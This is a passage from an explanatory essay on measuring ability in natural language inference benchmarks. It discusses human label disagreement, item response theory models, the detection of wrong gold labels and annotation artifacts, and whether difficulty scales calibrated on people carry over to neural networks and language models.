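|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench has headphones on | A woman is listening to music. | entailment | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
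| Someone glides at sunrise under a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | entailment | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit | Annexing Cuba is a great idea. | contradiction | 69 contradiction, 31 neutral |
| I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. | I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. | neutral | 66 entailment, 32 neutral, 2 contradiction |
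| Sorry but that's how it is. | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it. | contradiction | 48 entailment, 40 contradiction, 12 neutral |

The headphones pair seems to have the wrong gold label. If 7% of people would choose entailment, a majority of five randomly chosen people would choose it only about 0.3% of the time, but we should expect a few such errors among 10,000 pairs. The parachute pair is different because no number of extra votes would settle its label.

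Nie and colleagues also had a second crowd label 200 pairs from each set, 100 times each. The two crowds chose the same majority label for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. The second crowd's majority label matched the original gold label for only 77.5% of the SNLI pairs and 66% of the MultiNLI pairs. A system that always gave this crowd's majority label would therefore have an accuracy of only about 66% on these MultiNLI pairs.

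These results show that the splits are reproducible, but not that both answers are legitimate. If a fifth of all readers misunderstand "most" in the same way, that error will recur in every sample. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) describes VariErr, a dataset designed to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Its annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, and a second round of validation marked each label as an error or as genuine variation.

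Choi tested whether difficult logical words cause the disagreement, using a program to search all 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs for words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what follows from a sentence. Hypotheses with such words attracted somewhat more disagreement, but these features explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs and didn't help identify the most disputed ones. ChaosNLI contains only disputed pairs, so the relation could be stronger in a full test set. Researchers therefore need people's answers to find ambiguous pairs, because scanning for logical words isn't enough.

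Annotators can agree on a label but read the sentence pair differently. *LiTEx* (2025) classifies the reasons annotators give and finds different reasons behind the same label. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) finds that the similarity of two annotators' explanations depends more on whether they used the same kind of reasoning than on whether they chose the same label. IRT records a 1 for both annotators when they choose the same label for different reasons.

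### Whether more context would settle it

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences are ambiguous, and found that they disagreed more when given more context. The experiment took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Some raters saw only the two words, others the two sentences, and others a whole paragraph followed by the hypothesis. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

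Longer texts are more tiring, so some of that increase may be carelessness. But carelessness should spread the ratings out without splitting them into groups. The advantage of the model with several groups also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result preliminary and suggest that people share default readings of single words but draw different conclusions from the additional information in a paragraph.

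SNLI allows a more direct test, because its premises are captions and the photos still exist. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five people judge each of 225 pairs twice, first with the caption as the premise and then with the photo. The photo changed the majority label for 51% of the pairs, but it didn't reduce disagreement overall. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, and the average change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

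The annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average confidence with captions was 5.39 for unanimous pairs and 4.67 for pairs on which they split three to two. They would presumably have given lower ratings if they had been guessing.

All 225 pairs were originally neutral, and Riedler and colleagues chose them so that the photo would often change the label. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about contradictions such as the dogs and the cat, where the photo would probably help more. A plain instruction to assume a single scene might also settle many of those. It wouldn't help with the headphones or the parachute, where readers already agree on the scene but disagree about how much they may infer from it.

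### The errors of a strong model

Ambiguity matters more as systems improve, because the clear pairs no longer distinguish one system from another. Nie and colleagues sorted the ChaosNLI pairs by how much people agreed on the label and found that 2020 models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

Madaan and colleagues inspected 40 MultiNLI pairs that a later model, Llama 3.1 405B, had got wrong. It was the largest model in their study. They found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every pair. Two of these pairs are in the table above. The model answered neutral on the Cuba pair, as 31 of 100 people did. On the Liddy pair it answered entailment, like most people, which is an error under the gold label. Conversely, its answer of contradiction on the last pair in the table counts as correct, although more people chose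 entailment.

Forty pairs are a small sample, and the finding would be more informative if 40 pairs that the model got right had been inspected in the same way, since some of those would be ambiguous too. The human votes provide part of that comparison. Llama 3.1 405B was often near perfect on pairs where people agreed, and its accuracy fell steadily as they disagreed more. Scoring it against the majority human vote instead of the gold label raised its accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI and from 64.6% to 67.3% on the SNLI part. The six models' average accuracy rose by five points on MultiNLI but fell by half a point on SNLI. Wrong labels therefore explain some, but far from all, of the errors on these disputed pairs.

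The information formula shows that scoring strong systems accurately requires difficult items, but disputed pairs also look difficult. Unless the labels are checked, a search for the most difficult NLI items will turn up many pairs on which people simply disagree.

### What an item's curve can reveal

Difficulty alone doesn't distinguish a hard pair from an ambiguous or wrongly labelled one, but the shape of the pair's response curve sometimes does. Let L(θ) be the probability that a respondent of ability θ works out what a pair means, modelled with the usual two-parameter logistic (2PL) curve.

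Suppose first that the gold label is wrong. Respondents who work out the pair choose the true label and lose the point. The others get the point if their mistake happens to match the gold label. If a share q of mistakes does, the chance of being marked right is

p = q(1 − L(θ))

This curve falls as ability rises, so a 2PL model fitted to the answers will have negative discrimination.

Now suppose that the pair is ambiguous and that a share r of readers, at every level of ability, takes it in the way the gold label requires. The rest choose another label and lose the point. Then

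p = r × L(θ)

This curve rises but levels off at r instead of 1. The table compares the two cases with a sound pair. It uses a = 2 and b = −1, and sets the shares q and r to an invented value of one half each.

| Ability θ | Sound pair | Ambiguous pair | Wrong gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
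| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The 2PL model has no way to describe the middle column, because its curves always approach 1. Since the success rate never exceeds one half, the model has to place the pair's difficulty above almost everyone in the crowd, even though any average reader understands it. The four-parameter model (4PL) adds an upper limit, d:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0 and d = 0.5, the 4PL matches the ambiguous pair exactly. Estimating d requires many respondents whose ability is well above the item's difficulty. The 2016 crowds included plenty of such respondents for their easy pairs, so one could fit the 4PL to their answers.

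The method assumes that a reader's interpretation is unrelated to ability. This is doubtful for the contradiction scales, which may partly measure how readily people assume that both sentences describe the same scene. A pair that depends on this assumption can get a steep, rising curve and look like an excellent item.

### Finding wrong labels in other benchmarks

Two studies have used these signs to find defective questions, though neither covered NLI. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, analysed 161 systems' answers to 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Their main model is a 4PL without guessing, and they call the upper limit feasibility. This limit was above 0.93 for about 90% of the questions but below 0.43 for about 5%.

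They inspected 60 questions by hand, ten from each of six groups, such as the most difficult and those with the most negative discrimination. Questions with negative discrimination, and those where the model had predicted the systems' answers badly, were flawed or wrong much more often than most of the others. The question with the most negative discrimination asks why the demand for rentals decreased, but the passage mentions a decrease in the number of good rental units, not in the demand for them. A question with a feasibility of 0 asks for two types of Turing machine from a passage that lists six, but accepts only one pair.

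Deciding what counted as a flaw was difficult, and agreement among the three authors who judged the questions was only 0.344 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Questions with normal-looking curves could also be flawed. One question about a European treaty had a discrimination of 2.1 and a high difficulty, but fewer than 1% of systems matched the official answer because the annotator had marked too long a stretch of text.

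Land and Bikel used seven benchmarks in their audit of 114 models. Four test whether a model can identify the best of several responses, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics or science. The estimated upper limit, d, was almost exactly 1 for most questions, so they found it too crude for ranking questions by how suspect they were. Instead, they fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared how well the two versions explained the answers.

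With d = 0, the 4PL formula becomes p = c(1 − L(θ)), the curve derived above for a wrong label, with c in place of q. Their test therefore checks whether the answers look more like those to a sound question or a wrongly labelled one. It flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they fitted. According to the reference judgments, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

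The 95% figure for the 200 most suspicious questions is harder to apply to NLI because it excludes questions judged subjective. These are the most common problem cases in NLI, and the test isn't designed to find them. If able respondents split evenly, a rising curve and a falling one fit about equally badly, so the question ends up in the middle of the ranking. Land and Bikel did find that questions without a single best answer tended to rank lower on their list.

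The reference judgments came from GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models and was also one of the 114 respondents. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but the strong models could all share a mistake. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models rejected the official answer, did nearly as well. Its precision was 91.5% for the top 200 pairs, compared with 72.5% for low discrimination in a 2PL model.

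A falling curve can occur even when the label is correct, because weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to relabel it. The same caution applies to NLI crowds. On the dogs and cat pair, the strictest readers might well be the ones who reject the gold label, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether the test should follow SNLI's convention or the stricter reading.

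### Dropping contested pairs

The simplest remedy is to leave such pairs out. The 2016 study did this in part by requiring four of five annotators to agree on a label, but five annotators are too few to reveal many disagreements. When Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs whose original labels had been unanimous, they still found some disagreement.

Dropping every pair without a large majority would solve that problem, but it would remove hard pairs along with ambiguous ones, since both can have low majorities. The remaining pairs would be too easy to measure strong readers or systems. A second round of review like VariErr's is better, because it can keep a pair when the minority made a mistake and drop it when both readings hold up. This takes more work, and the test still wouldn't cover how systems handle ambiguity, which is common in ordinary language.

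For *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote inference pairs from research abstracts and tried to make them uncontroversial, but they still disagreed about whether axioms that "resemble" others could be the same axioms. They reconsidered a pair when at least four of five language models gave a different label, and discarded it if they found it controversial. This procedure favours the models, because it removes disputed pairs they got wrong and keeps equally disputed ones they got right.

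### Modelling the choice of label

Instead of reducing three labels to right and wrong, one can model which label a respondent chooses. In the nominal response model, each label k of an item has a slope s_k and a baseline t_k, and the probability of choosing it is

P(k | θ) = exp(s_k θ + t_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m θ + t_m)

where the sum runs over all three labels. The log odds between two labels change with ability only if their slopes differ. Take invented values for the dogs and cat pair, with slope and baseline 0 for both neutral and contradiction, and slope −2 and baseline −3 for entailment:

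| Ability θ | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Contradiction and neutral are equally likely at every ability level, so choosing between them doesn't affect the estimate of θ. Choosing entailment lowers it considerably. Right-or-wrong grading would count neutral and entailment as equally wrong, although only entailment suggests that the respondent misunderstood the sentences.

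This is probably the best way to keep ambiguous pairs in a test of ability, but it has drawbacks. Each pair needs four free parameters instead of two, and labels that few people choose provide little data for estimating them. More importantly, nothing in the model identifies the correct answers. Reversing the sign of every ability and every slope gives the same probabilities, so a researcher needs some pairs with undisputed labels to determine which end of the scale represents high ability. Even then, "ability" means answering as the respondents at that end do, including any mistake they share. A habit such as assuming that both sentences describe the same scene can still influence θ if it affects many pairs.

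Several older models also work without gold labels. Lalor and colleagues mention one called DARE, which estimates ability, difficulty and the correct answers together. Its developers tested it on 120 people's answers to a 60-question intelligence test. But like Dawid and Skene's model, it assumes that each question has one correct answer.

### Scoring against the distribution of human labels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and Nie and colleagues go further and recommend scoring systems by how well they predict the whole distribution of human answers. Nie and colleagues measure the distance between a system's probabilities for the three labels, q, and the human shares, p, with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

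JSD = √( ½ Σ p_k log(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log(q_k/m_k) ), where m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. If people split evenly between neutral and contradiction, a system that does the same has a distance of 0. A system that puts all its probability on either of those labels has a distance of 0.56, and one that puts it all on entailment has a distance of 1. If the gold label is contradiction, accuracy gives full credit for contradiction and none for neutral, even though the two predictions are equally far from people's judgments.

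On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the best model of 2020 had an average distance of 0.22 from the human votes, while two human crowds were only 0.06 apart. On the MultiNLI part, the best model was slightly further from the human votes than a baseline that gives each label a probability of one third. More accurate models weren't reliably closer to the human votes. Madaan and colleagues found that newer models were closer than this baseline, and larger models closer than smaller ones, but all were still much further from the human votes than two crowds were from each other.

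This approach loses the distinctive outputs of the 2016 proposal, which were difficulty, ability and a percentile among people. It also can't score one person fairly, because a person normally gives a single label, and either of the two labels on an evenly split pair would give a distance of 0.56. It requires about 100 labels per pair and counts careless or mistaken votes as part of the target. A system's probabilities may also express its confidence in one answer rather than a forecast of how people would vote. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the probabilities of the model they tested tended to reflect its confidence on a dataset as a whole rather than the uncertainty of individual pairs.

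A sensible compromise for measuring ability relative to people is to estimate θ from pairs whose labels a review has confirmed, and to report the distance from human votes separately for contested pairs.

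## Whether a scale calibrated on people applies to models

In 2016, the LSTM came out at about the 94th percentile of people on one of the two contradiction scales. Lalor, Wu and Yu calculated that figure from curves fitted to the workers' answers, which works only if the curves describe networks as well as people. A network with a given θ must have the same chance of labelling each pair correctly as a person with that θ:

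P(x_i = 1 | θ, network) = P(x_i = 1 | θ, person), for every item i and every θ

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way across groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that until someone has tested for this, a language model's score on a human test doesn't mean the same thing as a person's score. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. They focus mainly on tests of personality and intelligence. NLI is a more favourable case because a network clearly can label sentence pairs, but placing a model at a percentile among people still requires the item response curves to be the same for models and people.

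### Differential item functioning

An item breaks the rule if it shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on which group they belong to. The pair about soccer and football players would show DIF between American and British readers.

Suppose a person and a network both score θ = 0 on the rest of a contradiction scale, then label the pair about the two dogs in the snow and the sleeping cat. Say the pair has a discrimination of 1.7 for both groups, but a difficulty of 0.5 for people and −2.5 for networks. The person has a 30% chance of giving the gold label and the network a 99% chance. A researcher who has only the human curve will overestimate how much a right answer shows about the network's ability. A right answer adds a(1 − p) to the slope of the log-likelihood, which raises the ability estimate.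 At θ = 0, this term is 1.19 on the human curve but 0.02 on the network's own curve.

In this example the curve has the same shape in both groups but is shifted, which psychologists call uniform DIF. In nonuniform DIF the slopes differ too, so the pair may favour networks at low ability and people at high ability.

To test an item for DIF, an analyst needs many respondents from each group and has to compare those of similar ability. One common method is a logistic regression for each item:

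log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃TG

T is the respondent's score on the test, which stands in for ability, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a network. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures how much easier the item is for networks than for people with the same score. If β₃ is not zero, the slopes for people and networks differ.

Lalor, Wu and Yu couldn't have tested in 2016 whether items work the same way for people and networks, because a single LSTM gives one answer per item. Even with answers from many networks, analysts couldn't tell whether every item was one unit easier for networks or the networks were one unit more able, since θ − (b − 1) equals (θ + 1) − b. They can only detect items that are unusually easy or hard for networks compared with the other items. They therefore have to assume that some items, the anchors, work the same way in both groups, and the networks' place on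 the human scale depends on which anchors they choose.

DIF can be widespread even when all the respondents are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether questions keep their difficulty for models when the language changes. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showed significant DIF relative to English. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by roughly 22 percentage points.

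### Human difficulty as a predictor of network errors

In the follow-up study on test set difficulty, Lalor and colleagues examined whether networks tend to fail on the pairs that people find hard. They used the same type of LSTM as before, a convolutional network, which looks for informative short sequences of words, and a Neural Semantic Encoder (NSE), which reads from and writes to a separate memory. They trained each on nine random samples of SNLI, from 100 to 500,000 pairs, and tested it on the pairs from the 2016 study. For each kind of network, they then fitted a logistic regression that used a pair's difficulty for people and the size of the training set to predict whether the network would label the pair correctly.

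All three kinds of model did better on pairs that people find easy, whatever the size of the training set. As training data increased, the odds of a right answer rose faster on easy pairs than on hard ones. Lalor and colleagues liken this to human learning, since students who practise also improve faster on easy questions.

The team repeated the experiment on sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They collected about a thousand people's judgments on each of 134 phrases from film reviews. Easy phrases again had better odds of being labeled correctly, but for two of the three kinds of network, the odds on the hardest phrases fell as training data increased. One of these hard phrases calls a film "a sleepy afternoon rental" that "gets the job done", and its gold label is negative. The researchers suggest that such phrases may be more subjective.

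These results show that human difficulty helps predict networks' errors. They don't show that people and networks have the same curves, and one result, the faster improvement on easy pairs, suggests that they don't. If networks followed the 1PL model with the human difficulties, their log odds on a pair would be θ − b, so extra training that raised θ would raise the log odds equally on every pair. In the 2PL model, the log odds rise by a times the gain in θ, where a is the pair's discrimination, so easy pairs improve faster only if they have higher discrimination. The 2016 scales give no sign of that for people, since the easiest of the five, entailment, has the lowest maximum discrimination.

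The regressions also combined difficulties from separate scales. A difficulty of −1.9 refers to different abilities on the neutral and entailment scales, and the 2016 LSTM was 1.7 units better on one label than on another. Entailment pairs are the easiest for people, so the label could account for part of the apparent effect of difficulty.

### A crowd of a thousand networks

For the 2019 study that ranked the dogs and cat pair, Lalor and colleagues estimated difficulty for networks separately so that they could compare it with difficulty for people. They trained 1,000 LSTMs on SNLI as what they call an artificial crowd. Identically well-trained networks would have made nearly the same mistakes, which would be useless for calibration, so they gave each LSTM a random subset of the training data and replaced a random selection of the labels with wrong ones. The resulting networks ranged from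 weak respondents, trained on little or badly corrupted data, to strong ones, trained on plenty of clean data. They also built a second crowd from NSE networks.

The researchers graded every network's answers to the 180 pairs and fitted the 1PL model to each crowd's results. They then compared how the items ranked by difficulty, rather than the difficulty values themselves, because each set of values is relative to the average of its own crowd. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

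| Difficulty rankings compared | SNLI pairs | Film review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the human crowd | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| People and LSTMs | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| People and NSE networks | 0.496 | 0.392 |

The first row shows that the human ranking has almost no sampling error, so noise in the workers' answers can't explain the low correlations in the rows below. A typical SNLI pair's position differed by about 40 places between the human and network rankings. The average difference would be 60 places if the rankings were unrelated.

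Lalor and colleagues find the positive correlation encouraging, which is reasonable for networks that learned the task only from labelled examples. But it counts against the 2016 percentiles, because the correlation should be close to 0.99 if items had the same 1PL difficulties for people and networks, apart from a common shift. This argument is a little weaker because the items differ in discrimination. Two items whose curves cross can swap order of difficulty between a weak group and a strong one, even if the curves are the same for everybody. The DIF regression could separate this explanation from the possibility that items work differently for people and networks. It needs answers from both groups to the same pairs, which already exist.

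Some of the differences seem far too large for crossing curves:

| Text | Gold label | Rank for people | Rank for LSTMs | Rank for NSE networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs playing in snow. / A cat sleeps on floor | contradiction | 168 | 1 | 5 |
| A girl wearing a hat made of newspaper unwraps something. / "The girl is going to find out what is under the wrapping paper." | entailment | 55 | 172 | 176 |
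| A film review whose whole recommendation is the name Anthony Hopkins | positive | 9 | 103 | 110 |

Rank 1 is the easiest. People disagreed about whether the dogs and the cat belong to one scene, but this pair was the easiest for the LSTMs. In the pair about the girl, people infer that someone who unwraps a thing will see what is inside. Understanding the review requires knowing that Anthony Hopkins is an admired actor, which a small network can't tell from the sentence.

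The 2019 study had a second purpose, which was to calibrate datasets far larger than any crowd of people could label. The usual software for marginal maximum likelihood was designed for about a hundred items, so Lalor and colleagues turned to variational inference. In the Bayesian version of the 1PL model, all abilities and difficulties are unknown quantities with prior distributions, and the answers Y lead to a joint posterior π(θ, b | Y). This posterior is too complicated to calculate, so the method replaces it with a product of separate normal distributions, one for each respondent and one for each item:

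q(θ, b) = Π_j q_j(θ_j) × Π_i q_i(b_i)

Each normal distribution has its own mean and variance. The algorithm adjusts these numbers step by step to make q as similar to the posterior as possible, which means minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖π) = E_q[log q(θ, b) − log π(θ, b | Y)]

E_q is the average over q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior's unknown normalizing constant adds the same amount for every q, so the algorithm can ignore it. The final means are the estimates of ability and difficulty.

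To check the method, the researchers applied it to the human answers from 2016 and compared the results with those of marginal maximum likelihood. The root mean squared difference was 0.158 for difficulties and 0.154 for abilities. That is small for difficulties that range over more than four units, and it suggests that the fitting method is not what separates people from networks. (The small number of items probably made this an easy test.)

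The difficulty estimates from the networks were also useful for choosing training data, where they don't need to match people's. When Lalor and colleagues trained a stronger model, MT-DNN, on 0.1% of SNLI, its accuracy was 82.4% with pairs of middling difficulty and 81.8% with random pairs. With 10% of the data, random pairs gave higher accuracy, 88.3% compared with 86.7%.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

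One reason a pair can be easy for a network and hard for people is that the network has learned the habits of the people who wrote the corpus. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. A hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label, since it follows from some premises and not from others. Yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%.

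The clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts, come from shortcuts workers took when writing three sentences for each caption. To get an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or cause. For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Some of these habits may come from the example in SNLI's instructions, where the entailed sentence has "animals" and "outdoors" and the neutral one ends with "to catch a stick".

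Both SNLI pairs in the table above fit this explanation. "Sleeping" and "cat" are among the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" is on the list because so many of the photos show dogs. A network can therefore label "A cat sleeps on floor" without knowing that the premise is about dogs, but people who have never studied the corpus can't use that clue. For the pair about the girl with the parcel, the length of the hypothesis is misleading. It has 13 words, and half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 are neutral, while entailed ones tend to be short.

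An artifact changes the shape of an item's curve. Let L(θ) be the chance of working out the pair from both sentences, and let g be the chance that a network answers from the clue instead. If the clue points to the gold label, the network's chance of a right answer is g + (1 − g)L(θ). If it points to another label, the chance is (1 − g)L(θ). With a = 2, b = 0 and an invented g of 0.6, the curves are:

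| Ability θ | Person | Network, helpful clue | Network, misleading clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

A clue that helps networks answer an item correctly acts like a high guessing parameter that applies only to networks. Lalor and colleagues found in 2016 that their items needed no guessing parameter, but they based this on people's answers.

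A few such items can change a percentile a lot. On the invented 20-item contradiction scale from earlier, three items that an LSTM answered correctly only because of clues could raise it from the 69th percentile to the 93rd. Contradiction is also the label on which the 2016 network seemed furthest ahead of people. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model that sees only the hypothesis has an average confidence of 0.84 on typical contradiction clues, compared with 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

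Clues in the hypothesis are a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for the LSTM's 94th percentile. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into easy pairs, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. Three leading networks of the time had accuracies of 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy pairs but only 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard ones. This was still well above chance, so the networks had learned more than the clues. The same split could help test the explanation on the contradiction scale. If the LSTM's θ were much lower on the items where the hypothesis alone isn't enough, and the workers' θ were not, the clues would be the likely cause.

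### People and newer language models

Lalor and colleagues expected that more sophisticated models would find the same items difficult as people do. The most relevant test used NLI items that linguists and other experts had written to cover particular skills. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, collected answers from 27 people, 57 LSTMs and 183 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They fitted a 1PL model to each group and correlated the difficulties, with 15 items for each skill:

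| Skill | People and transformers | People and LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between word meanings | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Quantifiers, such as "all" and "some" | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| "And", "or", "if" and similar operators | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge of the world | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Time and number | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Negation within words | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Transformers matched people much better than LSTMs did on three skills, but not on the others. These figures are rough, because with 15 items a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value between about 0.14 and 0.85, and 27 people are far fewer than the 150 that Livingston gives as a minimum for this item response model. On negation, the models got 55% right, while people got over 90% right, which left little variation in difficulty to predict.

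The study also found that the correlation between success on an item and the total score, a simple measure of discrimination, was no more similar between people and models than between people and random guessing. This result matters more than the correlations in difficulty for whether an item has the same curve for people and models. The 2016 scores weight each right answer by how well the item discriminates among people. If an item discriminates well among people but poorly among models, its weight is wrong for models.

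Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether item response curves fitted to people also describe models. They took multiple-choice questions from a US national school assessment, which publishes 3PL parameters estimated from students' answers, and used the parameters to calculate an average student's chance of answering each question correctly. They then compared these chances with the probabilities that 18 language models gave to the right answers, after adjusting each model's overall confidence to match the students' as closely as possible. The students' actual success rates correlated almost perfectly with the curves. The models' correlations were mostly weak, and for some history questions they were negative, meaning that the models tended to be more confident on questions students found harder.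 Correlations were highest for reading questions, which is mildly encouraging for NLI. The models' responses were much more similar to each other than to people's.

Many human tests are also too easy for newer models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as a class of students and fitted the 1PL model to their answers. The rank correlation between the resulting difficulties and human difficulty was 0.13 on questions from the US medical licensing exam and between 0.30 and 0.39 on three tests of reading and mathematics. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70% were solved by more than nine in ten models. On each test, at most 1.3% of the questions that were easy for people were failed by most models.

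Part of the low correlation is a ceiling effect. If nearly all the models solve three quarters of the medical questions, their answers contain almost no information about how to rank those questions by difficulty. The result still means that human difficulty is a poor predictor of where the models will fail, but it doesn't prove that the models have a different order of difficulty. Telling the models to answer like a weak student didn't help, since it typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

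Differences also appear on sentences that both groups find hard. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models simple questions about seven kinds of confusing sentence. Four kinds were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. For example, "The policeman saw the lights were off" at first seems to say that the policeman saw the lights. Another kind had clauses nested inside each other. Some models ranked the seven kinds much as people did, with a correlation of up to 0.93, and larger models tended to match people better.

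The sizes of the gaps were not similar. People answered 29.7% of the questions correctly for sentences like the one about the policeman and 32.3% for the nested ones, a difference of about 0.1 in log odds. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort got 45% and 98%, a difference of about 4.1. In the 1PL model, that difference should be the same for every respondent, whatever their ability. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 improved by 47 points on the policeman type and not at all on the nested type. An item's curve can therefore depend on how a model is run as well as on which model it is. (The conditions weren't equal either. People saw the words flash by one at a time and had five seconds to answer.)

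Results from 2026 also show a real link between difficulty for people and difficulty for models, with large exceptions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) fitted people's and models' answers together but gave each item a separate difficulty for people and for each model. Human difficulty correlated at −0.40 with success for a GPT model and −0.58 for a Llama model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers examined those puzzles and found no single reason for its success.

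Some of the correlation between human and model difficulty may not reflect a shared ability. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with people about how to classify a text mostly when people also disagree with each other. Models also disagree more with each other on those texts. An ambiguous NLI pair with a somewhat arbitrary gold label would look difficult for both people and models for the same reason, which would raise the correlation without showing that they reason alike.

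### What a human percentile can mean

A percentile among people still meaningfully describes a network's result. On the 2016 scales, a network's score depends on W, the sum of the discriminations of the items it got right, so anyone can count how many workers had a lower W. Like a comparison of accuracies, this doesn't require equal curves. The percentile applies only to those items and those workers, but it is more informative than accuracy alone because it shows how well people did on the same pairs.

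Using the percentile to predict other results causes problems. For a person with a θ of 1.54, the LSTM's score on the first contradiction scale, the IRT model predicts an 85% chance of success on another contradiction pair with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.7. That prediction would be reasonable for a new worker from the same population. For an LSTM with the same θ, the true chance could be close to 100% if the hypothesis mentions a sleeping cat and much lower if its wording suggests another label. The standard error of θ doesn't cover this uncertainty, because its formula assumes that the human curves are right.

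The claim that a network is "better than 94% of people at recognizing contradictions" is too strong. It generalizes from 20 calibrated pairs to a skill, and the evidence that those pairs measure the same skill in people and networks is weak. A low percentile can likewise understate a network's ability, since the network may fail on a few kinds of pair that people find trivial and be excellent at the rest.

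An IRT model could include several abilities instead of one. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares people and question-answering systems in one IRT framework, objects to assuming a single skill, because that implies that anyone who can answer a hard history question can also answer an easier science question. With several abilities, a person and a network can have different profiles, but there is no single percentile to report.

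Researchers who want to keep the percentile can test it by estimating a system's θ from half of the items, using the human curves to predict its results on the other half, and checking whether the errors are larger than they are for people. They should split the items by a feature that may affect systems and people differently, such as whether the hypothesis alone reveals the label. A random split would put the same mixture of clues in both halves and could hide the difference. If the errors are no larger than they are for people across several such splits, the human scale works for that system in practice, at least on pairs of the same kind.

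## Calibrating on the answers of models

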